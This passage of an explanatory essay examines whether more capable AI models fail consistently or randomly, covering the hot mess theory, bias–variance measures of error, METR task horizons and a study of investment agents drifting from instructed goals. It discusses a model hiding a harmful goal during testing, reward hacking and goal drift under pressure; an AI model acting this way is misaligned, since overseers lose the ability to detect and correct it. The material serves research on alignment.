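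This is the best evidence that a common factor influences a model's answers about plans and its answers about money, though that factor may not be patience alone. Mráz and Shenk warn that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and preventive. In one of their examples, the short-term answer to a system failure is to contain the damage, while the long-term answer is to redesign the system. A vector built from such pairs could make a model's answers more abstract or less urgent, and either change could affect whether it chooses to wait for money.

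They also tested whether steering affects planning, using 180 requests for travel itineraries. A moderate push towards the long term raised the share of common-sense checks that the itineraries passed. A push towards the short term or a very strong push towards the long term lowered it. Hardly any itinerary from the unsteered model met every requirement, so the moderate push made the plans more plausible without increasing the number that would have worked.

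## Whether more capable models fail consistently or at random

Language models rank outcomes consistently in some tests and contradict themselves in others. Two theories make opposite predictions about how this will change as AI systems become more capable. According to the coherence argument, inconsistent agents lose things they value, so capable agents will become consistent. According to the hot mess theory, more intelligent agents behave less as if they were pursuing a single goal. If the first theory is right, the main danger is a capable system that steadily pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. If the second is right, unpredictable accidents are more likely.

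### Pressure to become consistent

A money pump shows that an agent with circular preferences can lose money, but not that anything will correct those preferences. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways a correction could happen. The agent may notice its losses and change its preferences, its developers may change it or select versions that waste less, or consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones.

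In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for evening-only access. It now pays $6 for less than it first got for $5. If the program values money, both it and its developers have a reason to change how it makes such choices.

Grace is replying to Rohin Shah, who argued that the coherence argument predicts nothing because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature twitching on the ground might want exactly that series of twitches. Grace answers that coherence depends on the preferences that actually produce the behaviour. If the program bought those memberships because it wanted both money and gym access, its choices conflict with its preferences, even if an outsider can invent a utility function that fits those choices. Grace also expects that resolving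 such conflicts would usually make an agent better at pursuing roughly what it wanted before, because it would stop working against itself.

Nobody knows how strong these pressures are. Grace points out that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, the choice problem that illustrates the certainty effect, after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

The coherence argument also lacks the mathematical proof that its supporters often cite. No theorem shows that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility can end up with less than it could have had. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's choices fit expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, including transitivity and completeness, but it doesn't show that violating those conditions can lead to losses.

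Completeness is the hardest of these conditions to defend. Suppose someone can't rank a piano against a holiday, and still can't when $10 is added to either one. An indifferent person would take whichever option came with the $10, so this person's preferences must be incomplete, and no utility function fits them.

Such a person could lose money by swapping the piano for the holiday and then paying $10 to swap back. They can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option they turned down earlier. Under this rule they would keep the holiday, and since they don't prefer the piano minus $10 to the holiday, they never have to act against a preference. This works as long as their firm preferences are transitive and they know which trades are coming. The arguments for transitivity in *Money-Pump Arguments* also assume completeness, so they don't apply to this person as they stand.

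Grace's three pressures could therefore produce an agent that never wastes money but still has no single utility function. They are a reason to expect capable systems to make fewer wasteful choices, which is a weaker prediction than the coherence argument makes.

### A survey of sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hot mess theory after noticing that people, who seem to be the most intelligent animals, often undermine their own plans. To test it, he recruited 14 scientists, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed 60 machine learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. They judged coherence by how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, and how far the entity was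 "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". None of the rankers knew the theory.

Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, those that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. Machine learning models ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The survey measured opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein calls it a pilot. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. They may also have mistaken complicated behaviour for inconsistency. Sohl-Dickstein notes that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people understand fewer of its actions.

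### Splitting errors into two parts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave models the same task many times and split the total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

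error-incoherence = total variance over all questions / total error over all questions

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, while 1 means its answers are right on average and all the error comes from variation around that average.

The researchers calculated the two parts in three ways and got similar results. The easiest to work out by hand is the Brier score, which treats each answer as a list of probabilities and adds up the squared differences from the correct list. The table applies it to one question whose correct answer is A, for a model that replies with a single letter:

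| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A 10% of the time, otherwise B | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| A 60% of the time, otherwise B | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The second and fourth models vary equally, but error-incoherence is 10% for one and 90% for the other. When a question has only one tempting wrong answer, its error-incoherence equals the model's chance of answering correctly. Error-incoherence across many questions is less predictable, because questions a model nearly always gets right add almost nothing to the total error.

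Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all with reasoning. The tasks included graduate-level science questions from GPQA and exam questions from MMLU. Each model answered each of these questions 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of solved examples in the prompt. The variance therefore reflects differences between the example sets as well as random sampling.

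The researchers also used SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real problems in software, and recorded which automated tests its code passed on each attempt. A fourth set of questions was about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. Some of these had no single correct answer, so for those they measured only how much the answers varied in meaning.

### Errors after long reasoning

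The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher in groups of questions that a model reasoned about for longer. On SWE-bench, it was higher for problems on which a model took more actions. Answers to open-ended safety questions also varied more when the reasoning was longer.

Models reason longer about harder questions, which could explain this pattern. On easy questions, a model will mostly be right, and its remaining errors may come from a few falsehoods that it has learned and repeats every time. On hard questions, its answers will more often vary between attempts.

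To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their error-incoherence was much higher. Longer reasoning is therefore not more incoherent just because some questions are harder than others.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why longer attempts vary more. A short argument may be able to support only one or two answers to a question, while a long argument can make any of them look plausible. The extra variation would then come from the question, whichever model answered it. This would undermine the claim that the reasoning itself makes models erratic, but errors after long reasoning would still be harder to anticipate.

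Another experiment counts against the claim that longer reasoning makes errors more random. When the researchers raised the limit on how much a model could reason, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. More likely, models reason for longer when they are unsure, and their answers vary for the same reason.

Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence much more reliably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging 16 answers cuts variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence to 20%. This works for exam questions, but an agent usually can't average over actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a file or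 sending a payment.

### Errors in larger models

The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on how difficult the questions were. Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed flat or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty.

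The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM calls this selective, since error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

A co-author replied that two of the paper's three main comparisons by intelligence show a clear rise. One of the two is the 2023 survey, which measured people's opinions about coherence rather than any model's errors.

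The other is an experiment in which Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to copy an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended closer to that point, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

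RobertM objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from pursuing a different objective. The objection is good because all the training data pointed to a single objective, so the networks had little opportunity to learn a wrong one. The experiment shows that a network can aim correctly on average before it becomes reliable, but it provides much less information about a system whose training rewards several goals, some of them by mistake.

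### When a steadier model scores worse

A more basic objection is that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while a model becomes steadier:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 25% |
| Later model | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |

The later model has a quarter of the error and varies less between attempts, yet its error-incoherence is more than three times as high. RobertM gives a more extreme example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all its error is random, but it makes hardly any errors, so it might be very good at pursuing a goal. By contrast, a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of zero.

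Hägele and colleagues state that error can fall while error-incoherence rises. They chose this ratio deliberately, because they want to know what a very capable model's remaining mistakes will look like, however rare they are. In the discussion of RobertM's critique, a co-author argues that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but do nothing in particular to change the mix of bias and variance. The same co-author would prefer RobertM's nearly perfect model to one with mostly consistent errors, because copies of the former would not all pursue the same wrong goal.

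Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. One of them wrote that "coherence" was a confusing name and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They also revised their summary of the research to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, because training itself could make such behaviour consistent.

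David Johnston, also commenting on the critique, gives a better reason to care about the ratio. Many arguments about AI risk assume that a model's skills will carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do. Such a model would still pursue its goals competently, so its failures should be mostly consistent. Largely random failures are therefore some evidence against the assumption. Johnston thinks this paper provides such evidence, but that it is extremely weak.

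That evidence would be missing in the case that worries people most, a model that hides a harmful goal during testing. Such a model would answer exam questions as well as it could, so its only errors would be ordinary mistakes, which might be largely random. In a reply to RobertM, one author classes this model as biased because it consistently achieves an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once it acts on the goal, but a test can't detect the bias while the model is still behaving well.

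### One word for three properties

Much of this dispute comes from using "coherence" to mean three different things. The first is preference consistency, which the tests for cycles and framing effects measure. The second is making the same error each time, which Hägele and colleagues measured. The third is sustained work towards a goal, with each step building on the last.

A model can have any of these properties without the others. One that always picks the first option listed repeats the same errors, but its preferences can be circular. A coding agent may fix a program differently on each attempt and still succeed every time. A model that ranks 500 outcomes with perfect consistency may be unable to plan a trip.

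Mazeika and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in more capable models, which doesn't conflict with the rise in error-incoherence on some hard questions. The models they tested chose between outcomes such as a kayak and a fall in poverty, where there is no correct answer and so no error to split into parts.

A commenter in the same discussion points out that the 2023 survey also combined different properties, because its first two questions ask whether an entity has one well-defined aim, while the third asks whether it undermines itself. A large company may have hundreds of aims and still pursue each efficiently. Raters who focused on the number of aims would rank it below a thermostat, but that ranking would not show that the company wastes effort.

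### Tasks that take a person a week

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of sustained work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt each task six times. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

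A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new problem, so the agent has to use what it has already learned. A series of unrelated small tasks doesn't count as a long one. A thousand one-hour maths problems, for example, are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them separately.

Long tasks require high reliability at each step. If a task has 100 steps, all of them must succeed, and each has the same independent chance of success, an agent needs 99.3% reliability per step to finish half the time. With 1,000 steps, it needs 99.93%. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so they don't need to be quite so accurate. But a growing time horizon means that agents either make fewer mistakes per step or correct more of them, even if the remaining failures are more random.

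*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Progress is slower on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the new tests of AI systems that models designed for them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model's ability to keep working towards a goal therefore seems to depend on whether it can check its progress, for example by testing its code.

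The figures also depend heavily on how reliable the agent has to be. Every's *The fallacy of the 16 hour agent* gives Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as more than 16 hours at 50% success, but only a little over three hours at 80%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at work inside AI companies, where models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for vague instructions and faulty tools. Some of the gap comes from whose work is timed, because an expert who already knows a project may finish a task up to ten times as fast as a newcomer.

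METR's results also give a different picture of whether failures are random. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the average error is 0.50. Variance contributes 0.08 of that, so error-incoherence is about 17%.

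By this measure, most of GPT-5's failures near the limit of its ability were consistent. But the measure is crude, because an agent can fail the same task six times in six different ways. Hägele and colleagues' coding measure is more detailed because it records which tests each attempt passed, but it can't show whether an agent that fails every test does so for the same reason each time.

### Agents that drift from their instructions

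An agent can also fail at a long task by gradually starting to do something else. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news and emails, such as complaints from investors about low profits, that favoured a competing goal. None of these messages told the agents to change their goal.

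The researchers compared the share of the budget that an agent invested in line with its goal with the share it invested when nobody put pressure on it:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was to minimise emissions.

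Some of this drift may be reasonable, since a human fund manager who received a series of complaints from investors might also adjust the portfolio. When Arike and colleagues told the agents to pursue only one goal and completely ignore the other, drift fell significantly for every model. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

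Another version of the test is harder to explain as deference to investors. The researchers instructed the agents to pursue profit first, as a means of reducing emissions later, and then return to the original goal. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted from that goal, either continuing to buy the wrong stocks or failing to sell the ones they held. The researchers found signs that agents increasingly copied the pattern of their earlier actions as their context grew longer.

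This is closer to time inconsistency than anything in the questionnaires about money. The agent had a plan and then failed to follow it when the time came. Its own past actions drew it away from the plan, so its discount rate played no obvious part. These models are now two years old, and agents that can finish a week of human work must be much better at keeping to a task. They may not be equally good at returning to an old goal after a long detour.

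### Finishing a long task and valuing its results

A long time horizon is not evidence that a model cares about the distant future. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might therefore finish a week of human work within a day. Throughout that day, it can choose each step using the instructions still in its prompt and the results of its earlier actions, without any view on how much an outcome next year is worth compared with one today.

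The reverse is also possible. A model may choose $110 in a year over $100 now in every test and still be unable to carry out a plan with 50 steps. The small Qwen3 model that nearly always chose to wait ten years for a larger reward could not take a deadline into account.

An experiment could separate a coding agent's ability to sustain effort from its ability to weigh later results by offering it two ways to complete a long task. One would pass every test today but cause a failure six months later, and the other would take more work and last. Both would require sustained effort, but only an agent that gave weight to later results would have a reason to choose the second. The instructions could not ask for durable code, because then the agent could choose the second option simply by following them.

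### Harm without consistency

Inconsistency would not make capable systems safe. In a discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's original essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter restates its reasoning as an argument with a false premise, that an agent can harm another only by being more coherent. If that were true, and more powerful agents were less coherent, the powerful could never harm the weak. But people, who change their minds and break their own resolutions, have driven many simpler and more single-minded species to extinction.

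Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges the problem and suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it uses coherently. In a made-up example, an agent with an ability of 10 that uses 90% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while one with an ability of 100 that uses only 30% coherently has an effectiveness of 30. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub therefore proposes asking how much influence a system has over its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

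Unlike consistent failures, random ones partly cancel out. If 1,000 copies of a model each shift an outcome by one unit in the same direction, the total shift is 1,000 units. If each copy's direction is random, the total is typically about 32 units. This supports the view that mostly random errors are preferable, at least where their effects add up and no single error causes a disaster that the other copies can't offset, such as deleting a hospital's records.

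But when the copies' random errors cancel out, any small bias they share remains. Suppose each copy's push averages 0.1 units in one direction, with a variance of 0.99. Bias² is then 0.01, so error-incoherence is 99%, and anyone who studied a single copy would see almost pure noise. Across 1,000 independent copies, the shared bias adds up to 100 units, while the noise typically adds up to only about 31. Averaging many answers likewise made o4-mini's errors more consistent, because it reduced the variance but left the bias. A model that millions of people use could therefore push the world steadily in one direction even if nearly all the error in each conversation were random.
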